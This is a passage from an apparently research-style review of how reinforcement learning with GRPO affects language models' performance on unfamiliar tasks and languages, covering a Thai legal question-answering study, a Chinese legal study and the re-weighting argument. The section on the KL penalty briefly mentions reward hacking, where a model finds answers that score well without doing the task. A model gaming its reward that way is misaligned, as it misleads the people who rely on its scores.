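# Out-of-distribution generalisation of reward-trained language models across domains and languages

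## Reinforcement learning, pretraining and what counts as out of distribution

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own answers. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how this training affects the model's performance on material unlike the training problems, such as other tasks, subjects or languages. Practice on mathematics may improve a model's answers elsewhere, leave them unchanged or make them worse. In a study of Thai legal question answering, the same training helped two models and hurt a third.

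Such side effects are possible because a model uses the same weights for all its answers. An update that makes one solution to an algebra problem more likely also slightly shifts the probabilities of everything else the model might write. The direction of the shift depends partly on what the weights already encode when RL begins, so this section describes the earlier stages of training first.

### The stages of training

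In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across a large and varied body of text. This gives it linguistic fluency and broad world knowledge, according to *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025). The resulting model assigns some probability, often a minute one, to every possible answer and every route of reasoning towards it. The pretraining prior is the set of these probabilities just before RL begins, although training stages after pretraining may already have changed them.

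In continued pretraining, a developer trains an existing model further on different text, such as legal documents or text in Thai, using the same next-word objective. This makes the vocabulary, facts and phrasing of that field or language more probable in the model's output.

Mid-training comes between general pretraining and the final stages of training, but the term has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which code, mathematics or instruction-formatted text is mixed with general data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as reasoning, without losing general ones. *OctoThinker* (2025) includes adding new languages among the aims of mid-training,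 which makes it harder to distinguish from continued pretraining, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) notes that some papers use the two names for the same stage. A workable distinction is that continued pretraining supplies text from one language or field, while mid-training supplies selected material, such as worked reasoning, that prepares the model for RL.

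Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Each example pairs a prompt with a reply that a person or another model wrote, and training raises the probability of that reply word by word, even if the model would not have produced it on its own. SFT on instructions with suitable responses is usually called instruction tuning.

RL trains a model on its own attempts rather than on given replies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores these attempts, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running software tests. Where no exact check exists, a reward model (a model trained to grade answers) scores them instead. Plain RL can therefore use only solutions that the model has already sampled, whereas SFT can show it a wholly unfamiliar one.

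Researchers use "base model" for the model an RL run starts from, whether it has only been pretrained or also instruction-tuned. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with purely pretrained ones in mathematics, but with instruction-tuned ones in programming and visual reasoning. The nine base models in *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) include both kinds.

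### One step of GRPO

Much of the research on transfer uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores each sampled answer against the others given to the same prompt. Suppose that a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The two correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones a reward of 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, dividing by eight rather than seven, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage":

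- for each correct answer, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73;
- for each wrong answer, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Every word in an answer receives the whole answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the words in the two correct answers and lowers it for those in the six wrong ones, including any correct steps in the wrong answers. Each correct answer in this group has three times the weight of a wrong one because there are three times as many wrong answers.

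A clipping rule limits the size of each change, so rare behaviour grows slowly. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system, shows that with the common setting of 0.2, raising a word's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 in one update brings no further gain in the training objective.

Many versions add a second restraint, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities, so training favours a change only if the added reward outweighs the added penalty. The penalty matters most with a reward model, since a language model that drifts too far may find answers that score well without doing the task (reward hacking). *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that long-form reasoning requires a large departure from the starting model anyway, and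 Dobler and colleagues also train without it. The re-weighting view of RL rests on the formula for the optimal policy, which assumes that the penalty is present.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case. Eight correct answers lead to the same result. In both cases, the reward gives the model no direction in which to move. A KL penalty, if present, still acts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the penalty dominated the updates in a test on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either always or never in 512 attempts.

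Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent when its answers are all correct or all wrong. If a group contains G independent answers, each with probability p of being correct, the chance that it is silent is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, this is under 1% at p = 0.5, about 66% at p = 0.05 and about 92% at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of eight. With groups of 64, the share falls to 17%. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 of its recorded attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%.

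Learning thus needs some initial success, and the success rate depends on both the model and the prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports results for a model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Under a prompt without worked examples, the model used the required answer tags in 62.6% of its responses but gave the right answer in only 0.08%, so 99.4% of groups of eight would be entirely wrong. With the same weights, a prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal. A failed RL run may therefore mean that the model lacked the ability, or only that the prompt did not elicit it.

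Trainers respond in several ways to groups of attempts that give no training signal. *DAPO* keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results. Dobler and colleagues discarded in advance every task that a 14-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts. Others try to extract a signal from the all-wrong groups, for example by penalising confident errors more heavily or by training on a stronger model's solutions. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared four such methods on two small models. Those without a teacher stayed close to the GRPO baseline, while those that trained on a teacher's output beat it on image tasks but fell below it on text and video. The paper proposes a rival method, but its comparison gives little reason to think that training can easily do without some initial success.

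### Success over many attempts

A model's average accuracy hides the difference between a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts and one that it never solves. Researchers use pass@k to bring this out: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

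If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 is about 8% and pass@128 is about 72%. Repeated sampling may therefore often solve a problem that the model almost always fails on a single attempt.

RL can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is above 99%. If the model after RL solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@128 falls to 50%. Whether RL has improved this model depends on whether one cares about its usual answer or the range of problems it can solve at all.

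Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to measure the range of problems a model can solve. With more attempts, however, a model has more chances to reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the RL-trained model. Software tests are harder to pass by accident, but multiple-choice questions are far easier to get right by luck. Guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of about 90%, so a high score there would show almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid crediting lucky answers to their artificial arithmetic problems by counting an answer as correct only if every intermediate step is also correct.

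### What "out of distribution" covers

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same kind of source as the training set, and out of distribution (OOD) if they differ from it in some respect. A claim that data are OOD should therefore specify the training set and how the data differ from it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, separates the type of generalisation being tested from the stage of training at which the shift occurs. A test may differ from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data, or both. This distinction causes confusion with RL. For example, Zhang and colleagues call arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations OOD because pretraining stopped at 10, but in some runs they use those same problems for RL, which makes them in-distribution relative to the RL data. For studying transfer, it is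 more useful to define OOD relative to the RL training set and record pretraining exposure separately.

The simplest shift is to harder instances of a familiar problem. In *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), a model practises counting rectangles inside an octagon and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure. Another kind of shift combines known steps in new ways. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, trained small models on strings of characters with two operations, one that replaces each character and one that rotates the string. Each training example repeated one operation, and the test mixed the two. *OMEGA* also includes problems that require a different strategy because the practised method fails or becomes unmanageable.

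A new domain changes the subject matter. The change may be superficial, as when Zhang and colleagues put the same calculation into a story about a zoo or a school, or it may require new knowledge, as in a move from mathematics to medicine. A new language changes the wording of the question and perhaps of the reasoning, but the task can stay the same. A new answer format changes the form the answer must take. For example, the *DAPO* training set consists of problems rewritten so that every answer is a whole number. A test that asks for a formula, a proof or a choice among four options differs from that set even if the mathematics is identical.

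Success on one of these shifts is weak evidence of success on another. Sun and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with 1,000 training problems for each type of test. Accuracy on logic-grid puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles, but in geometry the gains were 31 and 8. Gains on separately practised skills mostly failed to carry over to problems that required two of them together, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

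Dobler and colleagues varied language and task independently. Across their nine models, training on English prompts raised accuracy on the trained tasks by an average of 25.9 points in English and 22.6 points in Thai. The average gain on untrained tasks in English was only 9.1 points. The benefit of training therefore transferred much better to another language than to other tasks in the same language, although the two drops are not strictly comparable because tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

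Comparisons of this kind depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting value. A rise in accuracy from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. The two measures differ more at low scores. In one *OMEGA* test, on greatest common divisors, accuracy rose from 6% to 10%, which is 4 points but a relative gain of 67%. Studies often write just "%" for either measure. Yue and colleagues report a difference of about 9% between two models on one benchmark, meaning 9% of the problems, so their figure is in percentage points. Ni and colleagues report that one model improved by 31.2% on a mathematics test but do not specify which measure they used.

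### The question in dispute

Yue and colleagues ask whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes better use of patterns already present in the base model. Zhang and colleagues describe a divided literature, in which some researchers treat RL as a refinement of existing capability and others report substantial gains beyond pretraining. On the first view, RL re-weights what pretraining supplied, and transfer extends only as far as the pretraining prior does. On the second, RL can teach skills that the model then applies to problems it could not solve before. On a third view, either result can occur, depending on how the training problems compare with what the base model can already do.

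A rise in accuracy on an untrained task or language fits all three. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know how often the base model succeeded over many attempts before RL began, and what its pretraining data contained. That data is unknown for most models in public use, so some of the experiments train small models from scratch on artificial problems. Researchers disagree about whether RL can make a model solve problems its base model had practically no chance of solving and, if it can, under what conditions that success extends beyond the problems used in training.

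## Reward training on legal tasks: the Thai study and its three base models

In *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three language models of the same size and architecture on the same legal questions with the same rewards. All three improved on new questions like those in training. On rulings from the Thai tax authority, the two models that had already received extra training on Thai text improved, while the third got worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the difference to that extra training. The result is suggestive, but the tax test has only 50 rulings and the models differ in more than their pretraining.

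### Three models and two tests

The three models have about seven billion parameters each and descend from Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5 are Thai adaptations that, according to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, were further pretrained on Thai text before instruction tuning. Every RL run therefore started from an instruction-tuned model.

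The training questions cover 35 Thai financial laws, including the Civil and Commercial Code and the Revenue Code. Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues (2025) describe in *NitiBench* how they built the collection. A language model wrote questions from individual sections of the law, the smallest units that state a complete rule. Legal experts then marked the section or sections that applied to each question, a second language model drafted an answer, and another expert accepted, corrected or rejected the result.

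In training, each prompt contained a question and up to ten sections of law. Some sections applied to the question, and the rest did not but had been ranked highly by a search program. The model had to write out its reasoning, give an answer and list the sections it relied on.

Both tests come from the NitiBench benchmark. NitiBench-CCL, the in-distribution test, has 3,730 questions covering 21 of the 35 laws, all written by hand by legal experts. Each question has one applicable section, and the reference answers average about 75 characters.

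The out-of-distribution test, NitiBench-Tax, consists of real inquiries to the Thai Revenue Department and the department's replies. It includes only cases from 2021 onwards, so that the rulings match recent law, which limits it to 50 cases. Each case has 2.6 applicable sections on average, and the reference answers are about 606 characters long.

The tax rulings are closer in subject to the training data than the label "out-of-domain" might suggest. The benchmark excludes any case that cites a law outside the same 35, and most of its cases concern the Revenue Code, which the training questions also cover. Both datasets are in Thai, but they differ in the form of the question, the number of sections the model must combine and the length of the answer.

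The search program created another difference between training and testing. The training prompts included the applicable sections, but the test prompts included only the ten sections that the program had found, and for the tax rulings it often missed the right ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the highest citation score that any model could reach at 0.922 on NitiBench-CCL and 0.481 on NitiBench-Tax, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tax test therefore partly measures how well a model answers when the prompt lacks the law it needs, which it had little practice doing in training.

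### How the reward scored an answer

The reward has three parts for form and citations, and a further part for the quality of the answer:

- **Format.** An output with the required tags around the reasoning, answer and citations earns 1. Any other output scores 0 in total.
- **Grounded citation.** An output that cites only sections from the prompt earns 0.5. If it cites any other section, its total is 0.
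- **Citation F1.** This compares the cited sections with the correct ones. Precision is the share of cited sections that are correct, and recall is the share of correct sections that the model cited. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- **Answer quality.** In one version of the reward, an embedding model called BGE-M3 converts the answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other version, a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acts as a judge. It gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much of the reference answer the response covers, and another 1 if the response does not contradict it.

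An earlier version of the study, *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025), describes milder checks. A model that produces a wrong format or an ungrounded citation loses the later parts of the citation reward, but the paper does not mention setting the total reward to 0.

One of the tax questions in the published study illustrates how the parts of the reward combine. A state agency signs a funding agreement for a research project and asks whether it is exempt from stamp duty. It is not exempt, because section 587 of the civil code makes the agreement a taxable contract for work, and the agency's commercial activities disqualify it from the exemption in section 121 of the Revenue Code. Suppose both sections are in the prompt, and a model replies in the right format that the agency is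 exempt, citing only section 121. Suppose also that the similarity score is 0.80, because the reply shares much of the reference's vocabulary, and that the judge finds no coverage and a contradiction.

| Part of the reward | With similarity | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grounded citation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Citation F1 (precision 1, recall 1/2) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answer quality | 0.80 | 0 + 0 |
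| Total | 2.97 out of 3.50 | 2.17 out of 4.50 |

A correct answer that cites both sections, with a similarity of 0.90, would score 3.40 under the similarity reward and 4.50 under the judge reward. Under the similarity reward, the gap between the right answer and the wrong one is 0.43, of which only 0.10 comes from the answer itself. Under the judge reward, the gap is 2.33, of which 2.00 comes from the answer. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, a gap of 0.10 can still guide training if all ten answers cite the same sections, but if the citations vary, differences in their scores will usually outweigh it.

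These totals assume that the parts are added together. The paper gives no formula for the total, but implies addition by describing one of its mixed rewards as a naive summation. On that assumption, answer quality makes up at most 1 point in 3.5 with the similarity reward and 2 points in 4.5 with the judge, so the two versions differ in how much they weight the answer as well as in how they assess it.

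For each question, GRPO compared ten sampled answers. Training made one pass through the data and used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and updates small added matrices. The SFT runs used for comparison had the same data and the same kind of added matrices, but made three passes at twice the learning rate.

### What happened to the scores

The study's main measure is a joint score, the plain average of three scores between 0 and 1: citation F1, coverage of the reference answer, and consistency with that answer. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, assessed coverage and consistency. Each figure below averages three rounds of answers from the same trained model.

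| Test and model | Base model | After SFT | After GRPO, similarity reward | After GRPO, judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCL: Qwen2.5 | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.753 | 0.724 |
| CCL: Typhoon2 | 0.591 | 0.684 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| CCL: OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.603 | 0.664 | 0.760 | 0.753 |
| Tax: Qwen2.5 | 0.373 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
| Tax: Typhoon2 | 0.336 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.389 |
| Tax: OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.378 |

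Every form of training helped every model in-distribution. GRPO added between 0.11 and 0.19 to the joint score, and SFT added between 0.05 and 0.09. Better citation was the largest part of the improvement. With the similarity reward, for example, Typhoon2's citation F1 rose from 0.360 to 0.683, while its consistency rose only from 0.855 to 0.876.

The study's abstract reports a 31% increase in the joint score "over instruction tuning", but the table shows that Typhoon2's 31% gain, from 0.591 to 0.777, is over the base model. The gain over the SFT version, which scored 0.684, is about 14%.

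On the tax rulings, training with the judge reward lowered Qwen's score by 0.031 but raised Typhoon2's by 0.053 and OpenThaiGPT's by 0.025. Qwen's loss came mainly from citation F1, which fell from 0.211 to 0.168, and from coverage, which fell from 0.333 to 0.293. Both Thai models improved on all three measures but still scored well below the commercial models in the comparison, which ranged from 0.431 to 0.509.

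SFT lowered the joint score of all three models on the tax rulings, mainly because citations got worse. Qwen's citation F1 fell by more than half, to 0.098. Consistency, however, rose slightly in both Thai models. The longer training and higher learning rate may also have contributed to the lower scores, so the result applies to this SFT recipe and does not by itself show that imitation generalises worse than RL.

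### The similarity reward and the judge on tax rulings

The similarity reward produced a higher joint score than the judge for all three models in-distribution. It used 104 GPU-hours on one GPU, while the judge used 264 in total and required a second GPU. The similarity reward also raised coverage more, even though the judge rewarded coverage directly. The judge did better on consistency.

On the tax rulings, the two Thai models averaged higher with the judge than with the similarity reward, by 0.033 for Typhoon2 and 0.012 for OpenThaiGPT. Qwen averaged 0.005 higher with the similarity reward, which is too little to matter. Some individual metrics changed more than these averages. With the similarity reward, Typhoon2 cited slightly better than with the judge, but its consistency fell from 0.547 in the base model to 0.493. OpenThaiGPT with the similarity reward reached the best citation F1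 of any trained model, 0.248, and also improved in consistency, but its coverage dropped from 0.337 to 0.250. A deployer who cares most about correct citations might still prefer the similarity reward.

To find the cause, the study compared similarity scores with the judge's scores on both tests. On NitiBench-CCL, answers with better coverage and consistency also tended to have higher embedding similarity to the reference. This relationship disappeared on the tax rulings. A wrong answer can share a lot of vocabulary with a long tax ruling, but it has few ways to resemble a short reference answer.

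For example, on the stamp-duty question, OpenThaiGPT trained with the similarity reward did not classify the agreement and concluded that the agency was exempt. The version trained with the judge classified the agreement first and reached the right answer. Both versions failed on another question, about whether a payment under a memorandum of understanding was taxable, because neither identified the memorandum as a contract for services. The researchers selected these cases to illustrate their account, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur.

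The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores training answers on coverage and contradiction, and two of the three measures in the final test are coverage and consistency. Some advantage on the joint score would therefore be expected even if the answers were no better in other respects. The study reports that the judge agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did on NitiBench-CCL, but it reports no such check on the tax rulings. In *NitiBench*, Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on coverage was lower for tax cases (0.83) than for the simpler questions (0.88).

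### The explanation by stronger priors

Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose that the Thai models had stronger priors for the tax rulings. Following Yue and colleagues, they suggest that these models could already produce correct lines of reasoning but did so too rarely, and that GRPO made those lines more frequent, while Qwen had fewer to reinforce. They also suggest that SFT disrupted the existing lines of reasoning or overfitted to the training answers.

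The best support for the explanation comes from the much larger in-distribution test, NitiBench-CCL. Both Thai models scored below Qwen before training and above it afterwards, with either reward. With the judge reward, Typhoon2 gained 0.163 and OpenThaiGPT 0.150, compared with 0.110 for Qwen. Something about the Thai models made them respond better to the same training, and the tax results also suggest this.

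The starting scores on the tax rulings fit the explanation less well. If the Thai models had stronger priors, one might expect them to do better before RL, but both had lower joint scores than Qwen. Coverage was almost identical in the three base models, at about 0.33, and Qwen was ahead in citation and consistency. The explanation could still be right, because a model with a low average score may occasionally succeed on many rulings, and RL could build on those successes. Measuring pass@k on the base models would test this, but the study reports only average scores.

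The changes also rank in the reverse order of the starting scores. Qwen started highest and its score fell, OpenThaiGPT started in the middle and gained a little, and Typhoon2 started lowest and gained the most. Chance tends to produce this pattern, because a base model that happens to score well in its three rounds will look worse after training, and an unlucky one will look better. This affects the final scores less, and the differences there are smaller. Typhoon2 with the judge reward finished only 0.016 above the untrained Qwen, and OpenThaiGPT only 0.006 above it.

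#### Differences other than pretraining

The Thai study describes its comparison as a controlled one that isolates the effect of continued pretraining. But Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT were also instruction-tuned by different developers from Qwen, on different data. Instruction tuning affects how a model follows a format, uses documents in a prompt and lists its sources, all of which matter in this task. A cleaner comparison would apply the same instruction tuning and then the same RL to Qwen2.5-7B with and without the additional Thai pretraining.

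It is also unclear what the Thai training would have contributed, though knowledge of Thai law and ease in reading Thai are both possible. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a successor to the earlier benchmark built from court decisions, offers some indirect evidence. It scores nine later models with Thai or legal training from 0 to 10 and compares each with a reference model. Four of the nine descend from Qwen3-8B-Base through continued pretraining on Thai, and their reference is Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. When the models answered from memory, two of the four scored about half a point above Qwen3-8B, one was level with it and one was 0.22 below. When the prompt supplied the sections that the court had relied on, the four ranged from 0.20 above Qwen3-8B to 0.67 below. Most of the larger models with Thai or legal training scored no higher than their references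 when answering from memory.

These models are different from the three in the GRPO study, and Qwen3-8B is related to the four Thai models but is not the model they were trained from. Still, the comparison casts doubt on whether training on Thai text reliably gives a model much knowledge of Thai law. If Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT did have better priors for the tax rulings, their advantage may have been in working with Thai documents.

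#### One model, five rewards

OpenThaiGPT provides a more direct check because its five training runs used different rewards or output formats but started from the same base model, and therefore the same pretraining prior. Before RL, its joint score on the tax rulings was 0.354.

| Training of OpenThaiGPT1.5 | Joint score, tax | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reward | 0.378 | +0.025 |
| Similarity reward | 0.366 | +0.012 |
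| Similarity reward, citations before the answer | 0.342 | −0.012 |
| Similarity and judge rewards together | 0.339 | −0.015 |
| Citation rewards only | 0.338 | −0.016 |

All five runs improved the model in-distribution, but on tax rulings two improved it and three made it worse. The prior alone therefore cannot have determined whether this model gained or lost. The paper suggests that the combined reward failed because its parts were badly balanced, and that training on citations alone neglected the answer. It offers no firm explanation for the effect of a smaller change, moving the citations ahead of the answer. Random variation between training runs could account for some of these differences. The study did not repeat the additional experiments with Qwen, so a different reward might have turned its loss into a gain.

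#### How precise the tax scores are

With 50 rulings, each counts for 0.02 of the average on every measure. Qwen's loss of 0.040 in coverage equals two fully covered answers per round of testing becoming completely wrong. For consistency, which is a yes-or-no judgement, a score of 0.57 on 50 rulings has a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 50) = 0.07. This is the typical error from testing on these 50 rulings rather than another 50 of the same kind. The same calculation for a score of 0.85 on the 3,730 questions of NitiBench-CCL gives 0.006.

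Comparing two models on the same rulings removes part of this error, since a hard ruling is hard for both. The size of the reduction depends on the scores for individual rulings, which the study does not report. The missing sections also make the test less informative, because a model cannot earn full credit for citations if the search program misses some of the applicable law.

The study's standard deviations come from running each trained model three times with different random seeds for generating answers. They show how much the score varies when the same weights are run on the same rulings again. They do not show how much it would vary if the training were repeated, because each combination of model and reward was trained only once. GRPO depends on randomly sampled answers, so a second training run could turn out differently.

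Even by this narrower standard, the results differ in strength. OpenThaiGPT's gains with the judge reward were 0.024 in citation F1, 0.030 in coverage and 0.020 in consistency, all smaller than the standard deviations of the base model's scores (0.025, 0.052 and 0.085). Typhoon2's gains all exceeded the corresponding deviations, as did Qwen's losses in citation and coverage. The contrast between Typhoon2 and Qwen is therefore better supported, although it comes from only one trained model of each kind. The study is good evidence that the same training can improve one model's performance on unfamiliar legal questions without improving another's, but much weaker evidence that pretraining in Thai is the reason.

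### A comparison with Chinese law

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, also applied GRPO to legal tasks and report better out-of-domain results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did worse on the Thai tax rulings after training, and its 14-billion-parameter counterpart. Their tasks were in Chinese, and Qwen's training data presumably contains far more Chinese than Thai.

Training began with SFT on 450 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, followed by GRPO on 6,981 examples from a collection of Chinese criminal cases (CAIL2018) and a set of legal examination questions (JEC_QA). The reward depended on the format and the correctness of the answer. The correctness score was multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which rose with the model's confidence in the answer after reasoning relative to its confidence when answering directly. This was meant to favour reasoning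 that contributed to the answer.

The in-domain tests included predicting the relevant article of law, the criminal charge and the sentence. For the out-of-domain test, Dai and colleagues used five sets of exam questions from another Chinese legal benchmark. The average results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model and test | Original model | After SFT on 450 solutions | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
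| 7B, in-domain | 61.4 | 62.6 | 71.4 |
| 7B, out-of-domain | 76.6 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| 14B, in-domain | 64.2 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| 14B, out-of-domain | 81.0 | 80.9 | 82.9 |

On out-of-domain tasks, both models scored 1.9 percentage points higher than the original models. The GRPO stage alone added 1.0 point for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger, compared with their scores just before that stage. On in-domain tasks, it added 8.8 and 4.8 points respectively. Most of the benefit was therefore on tasks like those in training, particularly for the smaller model.

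The held-out examinations may also be closer to the training data than the term "held-out" implies. JEC_QA draws its questions from China's national judicial examination, and one of the five test sets, NJE, appears to come from the same examination. Both models improved most over their original versions on NJE, by 5.6 points for the smaller and 3.0 for the larger. The average gain on the other four sets is about 1.0 point for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Dai and colleagues report no check for overlapping questions and no variation between runs, so gains of this size are uncertain.

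The Chinese result could mean that RL transfers better in a language the base model knows well, but it could equally mean that the Chinese test was easier. The Chinese models answered about four in five of the held-out questions correctly before any legal training, and the questions came from exams in a legal system that the training data also covered. The Thai models were tested on official rulings that required several sections of law, some of them missing from the prompt, and started with joint scores below 0.38.

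## The view that reinforcement learning re-weights what pretraining supplied

Many researchers think that RL only changes how often a model gives answers that pretraining already made possible. Akarajaradwong and colleagues applied this view when they explained their Thai results by stronger priors. The view rests on a mathematical argument, and experiments on small and large models support much of it.

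### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

In RL, a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its answers. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best possible policy. Ni and colleagues use this formula to argue that GRPO cannot discover completely new solutions.

Take a single prompt x. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, π(y|x) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training seeks the π that maximises

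Σ π(y|x) R(y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / q(y|x)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base model, and β sets how heavily it counts. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no further benefit. Setting the derivative to zero, on the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

log[π(y|x) / q(y|x)] = R(y)/β + c,

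where c is the same for every answer. It follows that

π(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) exp(R(y)/β).

The best policy is therefore the base model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by a = exp(1/β), after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Let Q be the correct mass, the total probability that the base model gives to correct answers. After the multiplication, correct answers have a combined weight of Qa and wrong ones still have 1 − Q, so the new success rate is

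f(Q) = Qa / ((1 − Q) + Qa).

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a. The results below are for a = 20, which corresponds to β of about 0.33.

| Correct mass before RL, Q | Success rate after RL, f(Q) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The gain is largest at Q = 1/(√a + 1), which is about 0.18 here. Below that point, a base model that puts more probability on correct answers gains more from the same training. Above it, the gain shrinks because less room for improvement remains. At Q = 0 there is no gain, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

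When Q is near zero, the gain cannot exceed (a − 1)Q, and long answers can make Q extremely small. Suppose a problem has one correct solution of 100 words, and the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole solution is then 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Ni and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a must grow exponentially with the length of the answer to compensate.

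The formula could explain why the same training helps one model and not another. Ni and colleagues gave several public models 30 steps of GRPO on different subjects. Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 percentage points on a mathematics test (from 45.2% to 76.4%) but only 5.2 on a pharmacology test (from 57.9% to 63.1%). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 1.4 points in mathematics but 16.7 in pharmacology.

Across four datasets, Qwen gained more where its perplexity was lower. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, so a low value suggests that the text is similar to the model's training data. Qwen started at 46.8% on a medical test, close to its starting score in mathematics, but gained only a third as much, so room for improvement does not explain the difference. However, four datasets is a small sample, and nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contained.

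### Small models with known pretraining data

To control the pretraining data, Ni and colleagues trained transformers of about 45 million parameters from scratch on their replacement and rotation tasks. Replacement uses a fixed table to turn TSKE3 into 4EUOT, while rotation by one place turns the same string into SKE3T. Each model saw 67 million pretraining examples, then 2,000 SFT examples of the familiar tasks, then 1,000 GRPO examples of either a familiar task or a new one. They varied how much of the new task the pretraining data contained and counted only exact matches as correct.

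| Familiar tasks | New task | New task absent from pretraining | New task included in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 replacements | 3 replacements | 0%, no gain | Gains of 8 to 39 points |
| 2 or 3 replacements | 1 replacement | 0%, then a gain of 6 points | Gains of up to 36 points |
| 5 or 6 characters | 7 characters | 0%, no gain | Gains of up to 21 points |
| 6 or 7 characters | 5 characters | No gain | No gain |
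| First set of symbols | Second set of symbols | 0%, no gain | Gains of up to 30 points |
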